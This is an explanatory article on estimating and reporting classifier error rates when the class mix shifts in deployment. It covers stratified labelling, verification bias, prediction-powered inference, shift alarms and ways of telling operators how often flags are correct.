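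Si and colleagues tested the method 100 times on each of five datasets of images, text and health records, and it kept the error rate below the limit every time. Prediction sets that ignored the shift sometimes exceeded the limit, as did sets that corrected for the shift but treated the estimated weights as exact. The only other method with the same guarantee usually produced larger, less informative sets, except when the shift was small and data were limited.

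A limit on the overall error rate still allows a high error rate on a rare class. If 2% of cases are positive, prediction sets that always contain only "negative" miss every positive, but their overall error rate is 2%, which is within a limit of 10%. Using a separate cut-off for each class avoids this problem.

### Averaging over a range of prevalences

Sometimes the developers know only a range for the prevalence, for example because a hospital group will use the classifier at many sites. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking experts for a lower and an upper bound and averaging performance over the range between them. The average gives equal weight to equal intervals of the log odds of the prevalence, because the prevalence of a disease can differ between populations by a factor of ten or more. On this scale, the midpoint between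 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 is close to 1 in 1,000.

At each prevalence, the method corrects the scores and applies a threshold that reflects how harmful false positives and false negatives are. It measures performance by net benefit, which puts correct decisions about positives and negatives on one scale, with a true positive worth 1. The average net benefit across prevalences has a simple formula based on the logarithm of the scores, so bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the test cases) can estimate its uncertainty with little computation.

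Suppose the running example's prevalence is between 1% and 4%, and a missed positive is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging the top band is then the best rule throughout the range. At a prevalence of 1%, its gain over never flagging in 10,000 cases is worth as much as finding 35 positives with no false alarms. At 4%, the gain is worth 307 such positives, and the average is 141. The average is useful for choosing between classifiers, but a site with a prevalence of 1% would get only a quarter of it, so the values at both ends should be reported too.

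The approach can also separate differences in a model's performance between groups from differences in the groups' class mixes. Flores and colleagues examined predictions of death in hospital from public intensive care records. The model had a higher AUC for African American patients than for white patients, but at equal death rates it was less accurate for African American patients because their scores were badly calibrated. The researchers caution that the public data included too few African American patients to generalise from this result.

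### Choosing a method

The choice depends on the kind of shift, how much is known about the prevalence, and whether the scores are calibrated on the development data.

| Kind of shift | Prevalence | Scores | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Known from an outside source | Any | Weighted error rates, with the flag rate as a check on specificity |
| Label shift | Known only as a range | Any | Weighted error rates at both ends of the range |
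| Label shift | Unknown | Not calibrated | Rogan–Gladen correction, then weighted error rates with a wide interval |
| Label shift | Unknown | Calibrated | Expectation-maximisation or distribution matching, then weighted error rates or LEAP |
| Covariate shift | Not needed | Calibrated | Average confidence with the original scores |
| Changed images, stable class mix | Not needed | Any | ATC or DoC, as a rough guide |
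| Unknown | Unknown | Any | None without labels from deployment |

Choosing between label shift and covariate shift usually matters more than choosing between methods for the same shift. In the running example, the predicted PPV is 27% under one assumption and 95% under the other, so labeling even a few flagged cases would show which prediction is closer to the truth.

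## Checking the prediction with labels and keeping it current

A predicted error rate depends on assumptions that only labels from the deployment population can test. A few hundred labels can be quite informative, depending on which cases people label.

### Random sampling and sampling by flag

Suppose the operators in the running example can label 600 of the 10,000 deployment cases. They could draw all 600 at random, which at 2% prevalence would include about 12 positives and 40 flagged cases. Or they could draw 300 from the flagged cases and 300 from the unflagged cases. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error in percentage points.

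| | 600 at random | 300 flagged, 300 unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | ±1.8 | ±0.6 |
| PPV | ±14 | ±5 |
| Specificity | ±1.8 | ±0.3 |
| Sensitivity | ±17 | ±22 |

The separate samples, called strata, have to be weighted back to the population. Let the miss rate be the share of unflagged cases that are truly positive, or one minus the NPV. Then

error rate = flag rate × (1 − PPV) + (1 − flag rate) × miss rate

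prevalence = flag rate × PPV + (1 − flag rate) × miss rate

sensitivity = flag rate × PPV / prevalence

specificity = 1 − flag rate × (1 − PPV) / (1 − prevalence)

Without the weights, the error rate estimated from the 600 labels would be about 37%, because half of the sample is flagged and most flags are false.

The variance of the estimated error rate is the sum, over the strata, of (stratum's share of the population)² × stratum's error rate × (1 − stratum's error rate) / number of labels in the stratum. A simple random sample would need about 5,300 labels to match the precision of the sample stratified into two groups. The stratified sample also gives a far better estimate of the specificity than the 200 development negatives did.

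Sensitivity is the exception, because these labels can leave it very uncertain. Suppose reviewers find 81 positives among the 300 flagged cases and none among the 300 unflagged ones. The PPV is then 27%, give or take 5 points. Finding no misses is weak evidence that there are few, because a sample of 300 has a 52% chance of containing none even though there are 20 among the 9,330 unflagged cases. When a sample of n cases contains no misses, the 95% upper limit for the miss rate is about 3/n, here 1%. At that limit, the classifier would have missed 93 positives and found 180, for a sensitivity of only 66%. The error rate would be 5.8% instead of 5.1%, so the labels still give a useful estimate of it.

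### Sampling unflagged cases by score

Measuring the example's miss rate to within a fifth of its value would take about 45,000 random labels, far more than there are cases. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) looked for a method that needs fewer labels. The Act, an EU law, requires social media platforms to report the accuracy of automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. Their example is a simple keyword filter applied to 1.7 million online comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but found only a third of the toxic comments.

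To estimate that third, someone has to find toxic comments among those the filter left alone. Wei and colleagues' recommended procedure uses the scores of a second classifier:

1. Sort the unflagged comments by score and divide them into bins of equal size.
2. Label a small pilot sample in each bin.
3. Give more of the remaining labels to the bins where the pilot labels vary most.
4. Weight each bin's miss rate by the bin's share of the comments.

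In simulations, this method reduced the number of labels needed by up to half, although poor choices of bins and allocation did no better than random sampling. Bad scores make the method less efficient but do not bias it, because people still assign every label.

In the running example, the middle score band holds 1,482 of the 9,330 unflagged cases and 12 of the 20 misses. With 300 labels, the best split is about 104 in that band and 196 in the lowest one, which gives an estimate as precise as 380 labels drawn at random would. Finer scores would help more. If 15 of the 20 misses were among the 500 highest-scoring unflagged cases, 300 labels split in the best way would give the same precision as about 640 random ones.

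*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a similar gain for a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. Drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten score ranges, instead of sampling at random, cut the spread of the sensitivity estimate from 0.034 to 0.014, but cut the spread of the PPV estimate only from 0.045 to 0.036.

One can also let each case's chance of selection rise smoothly with its score, instead of using bins, and weight each label by the inverse of that chance. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that does this to estimate the share of daily views that go to content violating a policy. Samples drawn in proportion to views times score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size drawn in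 proportion to views alone.

Favouring high scores too strongly when sampling can widen the confidence interval. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, sampling by score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. This is because a violation with a low score then almost never enters the sample, and when one does, it counts for a huge number of views.

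*Needle in a Haystack* (2020) tests sampling schemes of this kind and says they should work well when the model's scores approximate the true probabilities. But a check matters most when the scores are wrong, so the lowest band needs a good share of the labels. In the example, even if 196 labeled cases from that band included no missed positives, the band could still contain about 120 of them.

### Verification bias

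Many organisations never label unflagged cases. For example, a bank investigates the payments its system flags, and a hospital orders a biopsy when a scan looks suspicious. Verification bias arises when the decision to check a case depends on the classifier's output.

If the operators of the running example check only the 670 flagged cases and count all the others as negative, they find 490 errors in 10,000 cases. The apparent error rate is 4.9% instead of 5.1%, which is a small mistake, but the apparent sensitivity is 100% because they count no misses. Raising the threshold makes them underestimate the error rate by more, and if they flagged nothing, the apparent rate would be zero. At the threshold of 0.98 from earlier, they would find the 20 false alarms but none of the 120 misses, so the error rate would appear to be 0.2% instead of 1.4%.

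Checking a random share of the unflagged cases removes the bias. If the operators check a random 5%, each miss they find counts as 20 misses in the estimate.

Follow-up that isn't random can produce the opposite error. If half of the 20 missed patients return with symptoms, along with 1% of the healthy people who weren't flagged, doctors will examine 103 unflagged people and find 10 who are ill, a rate of 9.7%. Applying that rate to all unflagged cases would give an estimate of about 900 missed positives, rather than the actual 20.

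### Late labels and treatments that change the outcome

Labels rarely arrive in real time, so a fall in accuracy may go unnoticed for days or weeks (Leong, 2026, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*).

Delay also causes bias if labels for one class arrive sooner than labels for the other. Suppose a bank treats every payment as legitimate until a customer reports it, and customers report 40% of frauds within a month. If 2% of payments are fraudulent, the fraud rate for the latest month will always appear to be 0.8%. If the bank corrected its classifier's scores to that figure, they would be too low. The bank can wait until nearly all reports have come in, or divide the early count by the share of reports that usually arrive within a month. The second method is quicker but fails if customers change how fast they report.

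A harder problem occurs when people act on the flags. If antibiotics prevent sepsis in a flagged patient, the record shows a false alarm. In the running example, suppose treatment prevents the outcome in 60 of the 180 correctly flagged cases. The recorded PPV falls from 27% to 18% and the recorded error rate rises from 5.1% to 5.7%, so the classifier looks worse because its flags led to effective treatment. Acting on the flags can also make the classifier look better, since flagged patients may undergo more tests and receive diagnoses that others would not.

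More labels of the same kind don't solve this problem. A silent run, like the one at Mass General Brigham, avoids it because nobody acts on the scores. After launch, reviewers can judge each case using only what was known when the flag appeared. If the stakes are low enough, the operator can also ignore a small random share of the flags and record what happens, for instance by letting a few suspicious small payments through.

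### Prediction-powered inference

A small set of human labels can also correct a large set of machine labels. This is the idea of Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Let f be the machine label of a case and Y its true class, both 0 or 1. The average of f over N unlabelled cases is a biased estimate of the prevalence, and the bias is the average of f − Y. People measure that bias on n labelled cases and subtract it:

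estimate = average of f over the N cases − average of (f − Y) over the n labelled cases

If both sets are random samples from the same population, f has the same expected average in each. The two averages cancel, and what remains is the expected value of Y, however bad the machine labels are. The sets are separate, so their variances add:

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(f − Y)/n

If we ignore the machine labels and use only the share of positives among the n cases, the estimate has a variance of Var(Y)/n. When N is large, the machine labels therefore help if f − Y varies less than Y does. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels with the correction, and 449 without machine labels, to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms.

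In the running example, using the flags as machine labels does harm. The classifier is wrong on 5.1% of cases, while only 2% are positive, so f − Y varies more than Y. The tuned version multiplies the machine labels by a constant. Chen and colleagues derive its best value, which for two classes is

N/(N + n) × (PPV − miss rate)

With 10,000 unlabelled cases and 600 labels, the constant is 0.25, so each flagged case counts as a quarter of a positive. The table gives the margin of error for the prevalence when all 600 labels come from the deployment population.

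| Method | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Class-wise (Rogan–Gladen) correction | ±2.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | ±1.8 |
| Counting positives among the labelled cases | ±1.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±1.0 |
| 300 flagged and 300 unflagged cases, weighted | ±0.6 |

Choosing the right cases to label helps more here than any correction of a random sample.

The method is more useful for checking a predicted error rate. Let f now be the predicted probability that a decision is wrong, which is 0.73 for a flagged case and 0.001 or 0.008 for an unflagged one. The average of f over the deployment cases is the predicted error rate, 5.1%. The second term measures how far off this prediction was by averaging the gap between predicted and actual errors on the labelled cases. With 600 random labels, the method estimates the error rate to within 1.0 percentage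 points, compared with 1.8 from counting errors.

#### Old labels or new ones

Chen and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than class-wise correction when the labelled cases are a random sample of the target population and the classifier is imperfect but better than chance. In their simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 60%, class-wise correction gave intervals roughly ten times as wide as the tuned method did.

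But the proof requires labels from the current population. With labels from the balanced development data, only class-wise correction gives the right prevalence, as the earlier comparison of estimators showed. Class-wise correction needs more labels, but they can be old.

Angelopoulos and colleagues include a version of their method for a changed class mix. They counted plankton in 329,832 underwater images from 2014, using 421,238 labelled images from 2013, when the ratio of plankton to other matter was different. The classifier's raw count was wrong, but inverting the confusion matrix (the class-wise correction) gave an interval that contained the hand-labelled count. However, their formula for the interval's width does not divide by Youden's J, so the interval is too narrow when the classifier is weak.

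#### Language models as labellers

At Pinterest, a language model labels the sampled content at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. The main danger is false positives. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one item in 1,000 violates the policy, a labeller that wrongly marks one harmless item in 1,000 produces about as many false detections as true ones. Human reviewers therefore relabel a random part of each day's sample, and the team corrects the published figure once the labeller's false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence of violations.

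### A class mix that keeps moving

A prevalence estimate goes out of date, so the operators have to decide how many recent cases to base it on. A longer window makes the estimate less noisy but slower to reflect a change in prevalence. Suppose the running example's classifier handles 1,000 cases a day, and the operators apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the flag rate in each window. The third column gives the smallest change in prevalence between two successive windows, in percentage points, that they would detect 80% of the time.

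| Window | Standard error of the prevalence | Detectable change | Average age of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.9 | 3.7 | half a day |
| 7 days | 0.35 | 1.4 | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 0.17 | 0.7 | 15 days |

A doubling of prevalence from 2% to 4% would show up within weeks, but a single day's flag rate gives almost no information about prevalence. The table leaves out the uncertainty from the 200 development negatives. That error shifts every window's estimate by nearly the same amount, so it affects the curve's overall level much more than its changes over time.

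With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Dobi and colleagues can detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% in a policy's prevalence using 7-day averages. This assumes that daily errors are independent. In practice, they found that labelling quality and changes in the topics people post about often cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does, and a larger sample doesn't reduce the variation from either source.

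#### Updating after every case

The expectation-maximisation method from earlier processes a whole batch of scores repeatedly. An online version updates the estimate after each case:

new estimate = old estimate + step × (adjusted score − old estimate)

Suppose the step is 1/1,000 and the current estimate is 2%. A flagged case, which has an adjusted score of 0.27, raises the estimate to 2.025%, and a case in the lowest band lowers it to 1.998%. With a larger step, the estimate follows changes faster but is noisier.

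The estimate responds more slowly than the step suggests, because the adjustment starts from the current estimate. If the true prevalence jumped from 2% to 4%, the estimate would close only about a fifth of the gap in the first 1,000 cases. Despite its name, the incremental method of Zhang and colleagues does not solve this problem, because it must sort all the cases by confidence before it starts.

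Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, add a prior distribution over class mixes, which acts like a set of imaginary earlier cases. Their method updates both the class mix and the prior after each real case. A constant, c, sets the number of imaginary cases. They show that a smaller c makes each update larger, so the estimate adapts faster but can drift away from the truth.

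The tests used CIFAR-100 and classifiers trained on classes of uneven size. KL divergence measures how far the estimated class mix is from the true one, and zero means a perfect match.

| Method | KL divergence | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation-maximisation, batch | 0.190 | 63.4% |
| Black box shift estimation, batch | 0.145 | 63.3% |
| Hu and Barria, batch | 0.079 | 63.3% |
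| Hu and Barria, online | 0.108 | 63.1% |

The online version estimated the class mix better than two established batch methods, but the corrected classifiers were almost equally accurate. Each test set had a fixed class mix, so these results do not show how well the method tracks a changing mix.

The published update also handles rare classes poorly. For each new case, it adds the case's adjusted score for each class to that class's count, then subtracts one. With two classes and a prevalence of 2%, the positive count gains an average of 0.02 per case and loses 1, which pushes the estimate towards zero even when it is correct. For the running example, the simpler update above or a moving window is safer.

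### Alarms for shift

Operators can also set an alarm to prompt an investigation when the scores change. Leong tested such an alarm on four safety classifiers, which flag harmful requests to language models. The alarm compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 streams of harmless requests with no shift.

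In each of 800 runs, a stream switched from harmless to mostly harmful requests, such as paraphrases or known attempts to bypass safeguards, after the first 500 requests. In 86.8% of the runs, the alarm sounded after the switch and stayed silent on a matching stream with no switch. It never missed a switch, so all the failures were false alarms. On average, it sounded about 40 requests after the switch with a window of 100, and about 46 with a window of 200.

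Depending on the classifier, 2.0% to 9.5% of the unchanged 500-request streams triggered a false alarm. At the same rates, a service with 10,000 requests a day could expect 0.4 to 1.9 false alarms daily.

More varied traffic made this worse. When Leong mixed ordinary requests with code, creative writing and long conversations, all harmless, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of that traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

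The high detection rate reflects an extreme change, from almost no harmful requests to almost all harmful requests. In a further test where only part of the traffic was harmful, the 100-score window detected the change 80% of the time when the harmful share was about 20%. In a simulation, CUSUM, a method that accumulates small deviations, detected a harmful share of 4% after about 930 requests. Its false alarm rate on varied traffic was 6.6% in one run and close to 100% in another, and Leong did not resolve the discrepancy.

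In the running example, a rise in prevalence from 2% to 4% would move the score distribution by only 1.7 percentage points, while the thresholds Leong reports for one classifier correspond to gaps of 19 to 29 points. The weekly flag rate is a much more sensitive monitor of the class mix when the class is rare. The alarm is better suited to sudden, large changes, such as a broken camera or a surge in a new kind of request. It reacts to changes in wording as well as class mix, and it doesn't measure accuracy, so somebody still has to label cases to find out what happened.

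### What each discrepancy calls for

A fall in PPV can have several causes. Each of the three changes in the table below lowers the running example's PPV from 27% to about 15%.

| What has changed | Flag rate | PPV | False alarms, share of all cases | Misses expected in 300 unflagged cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.7% | 27% | 4.9% | 0.6 | 5.1% |
| Prevalence falls to 1% | 5.9% | 15% | 5.0% | 0.3 | 5.1% |
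| Specificity falls to 90% | 11.6% | 16% | 9.8% | 0.7 | 10.0% |
| Sensitivity falls to 45% | 5.8% | 16% | 4.9% | 3.5 | 6.0% |

The flag rate and the PPV together reveal the fall in specificity, because the share of all cases that are false alarms doubles. A fall in prevalence and a fall in sensitivity change both figures in almost the same way, so the unflagged sample is needed to tell them apart. The chance of finding two or more misses among its 300 cases is 86% if sensitivity has fallen to 45%, but only 4% if prevalence has fallen to 1%.

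The response depends on which rates have moved by more than sampling error:

| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| PPV or flag rate has moved, while sensitivity and specificity match the development data | Changed class mix | New weights: re-estimate the prevalence, correct the scores and threshold, and recalculate the error rate |
| Sensitivity and specificity have moved in opposite directions, and the AUC is stable | All scores have shifted up or down, for example after a change of scanner | New labels to recalibrate the scores and reset the threshold |
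| Sensitivity or specificity is worse, and the AUC has fallen | The classifier separates the classes less well | New labels to measure the current error rate, then retraining if no threshold is good enough |
| Current labellers disagree with the old labels on the same old cases | Changed labelling practice | Relabel the development data under the current definition before judging the classifier |
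| An alarm sounds, but the labels match the predictions | A harmless change or a false alarm | Keep the classifier and update the alarm's reference sample |

New class weights cannot correct for a change within a class. If specificity falls to 90% and the operators attribute the extra flags to the class mix, the Rogan–Gladen formula will give a prevalence of 7.8% from the flag rate of 11.6%. They would then predict a PPV of 60%, almost four times the true value, and raise the scores when they should lower them. Labeling a sample of 300 flagged cases would reveal the mistake, because it would contain about 47 positives, not the predicted 181.

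A difference from the development estimate doesn't always indicate a shift. If the specificity measured on the new labels is 93.5%, it is within the development interval of 91% to 97%, so the original 95% may have been high by chance. The operators should use the new figure in either case, because it is more precise and comes from the population they are working with.

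## Reporting the error rate to the people who act on it

The running example has three figures close to 95%. The classifier is right on 94.9% of all deployment cases, it leaves 95% of negatives unflagged, and 94.7% of its flags were correct on the balanced test set. An operator who reads "95% accurate" will probably think that 95% of flags are correct, but in deployment only 27% are.

Readers can make a similar mistake with sensitivity. They may take "the classifier finds 90% of positives" to mean "90% of the cases it finds are positive", a confusion psychologists call the inverse fallacy. They can also misread scores. A score of 0.90 means a 90% chance only where half of all cases are positive. At a prevalence of 2%, it means a 16% chance, and readers can't tell from the score alone which population it refers to.

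### Base rates and natural frequencies

In 1978, Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. The correct answer is about 2%, but only 11 of the 60 gave it, and the most common answer was 95%. Much of the research reviewed in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* uses variants of this problem.

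Later results were similar. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites a study in which 95 of 100 physicians put the PPV of a screening mammogram at 70% to 80%, when it was 7.8%. According to *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed a task like this. The usual explanation is base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to how common the disease is.

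Readers can work out the PPV more easily from natural frequencies, which are counts from a single imagined population, such as "of 10,000 cases, 200 are positive, and the classifier flags 180 of them and 490 of the others". These counts already reflect the prevalence, so the PPV is 180 out of the 670 flagged cases. With percentages, the reader first has to multiply the sensitivity by the prevalence and the false positive rate by the share of negatives.

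Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, gave 48 physicians four diagnostic problems. The physicians solved 10% of them when the information came as probabilities and 46% when it came as natural frequencies. In a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017), correct answers rose from 4% to 24% across many studies, most of which did not test doctors. Natural frequencies help a great deal, but most people still get the answer wrong if they have to work it out themselves, so it is safer to print the PPV next to the counts.

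Besides neglecting the base rate, clinicians may use a wrong one. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* found that primary care practitioners overestimated the probability of disease by a factor of 2 to 10. Most of the error was in their estimates before the test. Their adjustments for the test result ranged from accurate to too large, depending on the test. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family physicians gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance of breast cancer before testing in the case described, compared with 0.2% based on the evidence.

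Many clinicians also understand the principle. *Why clinicians overtest* cites a survey in which only 10% of physicians thought a test has the same PPV in screening as in diagnosis. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found that surgeons neglected base rates to varying degrees.

In the running example, an operator who believes that 10% of cases are positive and applies Bayes' rule correctly will conclude that 67% of flags are right. If the 10% figure is wrong, teaching the operator Bayes' rule would not correct it, but stating the assumed prevalence in the report might.

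### Rare targets and false alarms

People also miss more positives when positives are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did and 30% when one in 100 did.

Part of this effect may come from haste. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and the excess misses largely disappeared. But the effect also occurs among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When radiologists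 read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

In the running example, people who review flagged cases have an advantage in spotting positives, because 27% of those cases are positive, compared with 0.2% of unflagged cases. The random checks from the previous section depend on the people who review unflagged cases, and if they overlook 30% of the positives, the estimated miss rate will be 30% too low. Mixing known positives into the sample, and removing them before calculating the miss rate, would show how many positives these reviewers overlook. It would also make positives less rare in the cases they check.

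Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore true ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students work on a computer task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. If the operators in the running example did the same, they would act on 27% of flags. If they also could not tell true flags from false ones, they would help only about 49 of the 200 positives, although the classifier finds 180.

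Frequent false alarms do not always lead operators to ignore true ones. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts at five US control centres and found that nearly half were false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but the researchers found no sign that controllers there ignored true alerts or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens and often act before the alert sounds, so they can judge for themselves whether an alert is true. False alarms do less damage when operators have independent information of this kind, which an operator who sees only a flag lacks.

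### Advice with the wrong confidence

The experiments so far concern tests and alarms without a stated confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied what happens when the stated confidence is wrong. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, with three options each time. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in all groups, but its average confidence differed:

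| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy | Participants who recognised the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

An error of ten points in either direction reduced the benefit participants got from the advice by about 40%, and most of them did not notice it. The uncorrected scores in the running example have a much larger error. They average 0.95 for flagged cases, when the right value is 0.27. But the experiment had no rare class, so the loss may differ in size when one class is rare.

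Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with another 126 people. They told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback after each practice task. About three quarters now recognised the miscalibration. Participants followed wrong advice from the overconfident AI less often but also rejected its correct advice more often, and their final results did not improve significantly. They trusted the AI's answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. Correcting the scores is therefore better than warning people that they are too high.

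People may learn to reinterpret a score through experience. *Learning to Trust* (2026) studies this with four kinds of confidence signal, including one in which low confidence means the AI is more likely to be right. The researchers made the signal clear enough for an ideal observer to judge the AI's correctness with 97% accuracy. Most operators have a harder task, because their labels are late or missing.

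Other studies show that people can also trust AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Participants who had seen its answers were right only 49.8% of the time, so many must have rejected good advice. Explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy. The odds that participants would adopt conflicting advice fell by 42% for each extra point of confidence in their own first answer.

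*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly dismissed AI judgments that were both confident and accusatory. Flags for fraud or AI-written text are accusations, so operators may discount them even when the PPV is high. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that overstating an AI's confidence can improve people's final decisions, presumably because people otherwise give its advice too little weight.

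This is not a good reason to leave scores uncorrected after a change in class mix. The size of the resulting error depends on the prevalence and is unrelated to how much people discount advice, so the two would cancel only by luck. It does show, though, that calibrated scores alone don't guarantee good decisions. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that the best way of using the advice is easier to learn when the AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with the person's.

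### A statement for operators

For the running example, a statement could read as follows:

> Of every 10,000 cases, about 200 are positive. The classifier catches 180 of them and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 490 negative cases. About 27 of every 100 flagged cases are positive, as are about 2 of every 1,000 unflagged cases. These figures assume that 2% of cases are positive. If the true share is 1%, about 15 of every 100 flagged cases are positive. If it is 5%, about 49 are. The figures were calculated on 1 December 2026 for a threshold of 0.50, using sensitivity and specificity from a test on 200 positive and 200 negative cases. They expire on 1 March 2027, or sooner if the weekly flag rate falls below 5.9% or rises above 9.3%, or if the scanner, the threshold or the definition of a positive changes.

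The overall error rate of 5.1% is missing on purpose, because it barely moves with the prevalence, unlike the PPV:

| Prevalence | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Error rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 5.05% | 15% |
| 2% | 180 | 20 | 490 | 5.1% | 27% |
| 5% | 450 | 50 | 475 | 5.25% | 49% |

A manager comparing classifiers may want the error rate, but it would mislead the person who answers the alarms into thinking that prevalence hardly matters.

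The limits on the flag rate are the rates that the classifier would produce at prevalences of 1% and 5%. If the flag rate falls outside them, either the prevalence has left the stated range or something else has changed. With 7,000 cases a week, the flag rate has a sampling error of 0.3 percentage points, so it would rarely cross a limit by chance while the prevalence is 2%. The expiry date covers changes that don't affect the flag rate, such as a drop in sensitivity offset by a rise in prevalence. Somebody should label a new sample before renewing the statement.

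The range covers only the uncertainty about prevalence. The specificity is also uncertain because it was estimated from 200 negatives, so the statement includes the size of the test set. Once reviewers have labelled 300 flagged cases, their direct estimate of the PPV, with a margin of error of about 5 points, should replace the calculated one.

The counts should also match what operators see. If a system can raise several alerts about one patient, as the sepsis model at Michigan did, nurses need the figures per alert.

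Before releasing the statement, the developers can show it to a few operators and ask them how many of the next 100 flags they expect to be correct. If the operators answer close to 95, the wording hasn't worked.

### Scores, rankings or frequencies

Frequencies describe a group of cases, so they help with staffing and with deciding whether to use the classifier at all. They don't distinguish one flagged case from another, as corrected scores do. Corrected scores also let the operator weight some mistakes more heavily than others.

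A corrected score can look too low to act on. In the running example, flagged cases average 0.27, which many people would read as "probably negative". But a cost ratio of 9 puts the threshold at 0.10, so a case with that score still deserves attention. The display should therefore show the threshold next to the score, for example "27% chance, act above 10%". Li and colleagues' participants adopted less advice when its stated confidence was low, so a bare 27% may well lead operators to ignore cases they should check.

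A ranking avoids this problem. It is also unaffected by a wrong prevalence estimate, because the prior-odds correction doesn't change the order of cases. It suits a team that can check a fixed number of cases a day. But a ranking always has a top case, even on a day with no positives, and it doesn't show the team where to stop checking.

Splitting the flags into two groups combines some of these advantages. Suppose again that 40% of positives and 0.2% of negatives score 0.98 or more before correction. Among 10,000 cases, the flags then divide as follows:

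| Original score | Flags | Truly positive | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 or more | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 0.50 to 0.98 | 570 | 100 | 18% |
| All flags | 670 | 180 | 27% |

Operators could treat the first group as urgent and the second as routine. If they respond to each group according to its reliability, as the students did, they will act on most of the urgent flags instead of about a quarter. They would still neglect most of the second group, which contains more than half of the positives found, so its flags need a fixed review procedure. The 80% is provisional because the developers could hardly verify the 0.2% it depends on.

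People who act on the error rate should get a range rather than one figure if the range affects their decision. If a flag is worth checking when the PPV is above 10%, it is worth checking at both ends of the range, because the PPV is at least 15%. A nurse can therefore work with a single figure, "about one in four". The person who plans the rota needs the range, because the number of flags per 10,000 cases runs from 585 to 925. If the PPV range included the 10% threshold, the operators would need more labels before settling on a procedure.

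Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* that giving a numerical range lowered people's trust only slightly. This may reassure organisations that worry a range makes them look unsure. The study tested public statistics such as unemployment figures, not alarms, but reporting a single figure that turns out to be wrong is still likely to do more harm than reporting a range that contains the true value.

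### What EU and US rules require

As of late 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the US guidance on AI in medical devices explicitly requires or recommends reporting the prevalence on which an accuracy figure is based.

Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to declare their accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the accuracy that users can expect and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. A different class mix affects any PPV, so there is a good argument that a provider who declares a PPV must explain how it depends on prevalence. But a provider could instead declare only sensitivity and specificity, or overall accuracy on a balanced test set, and the Act does not specify which metrics are relevant.

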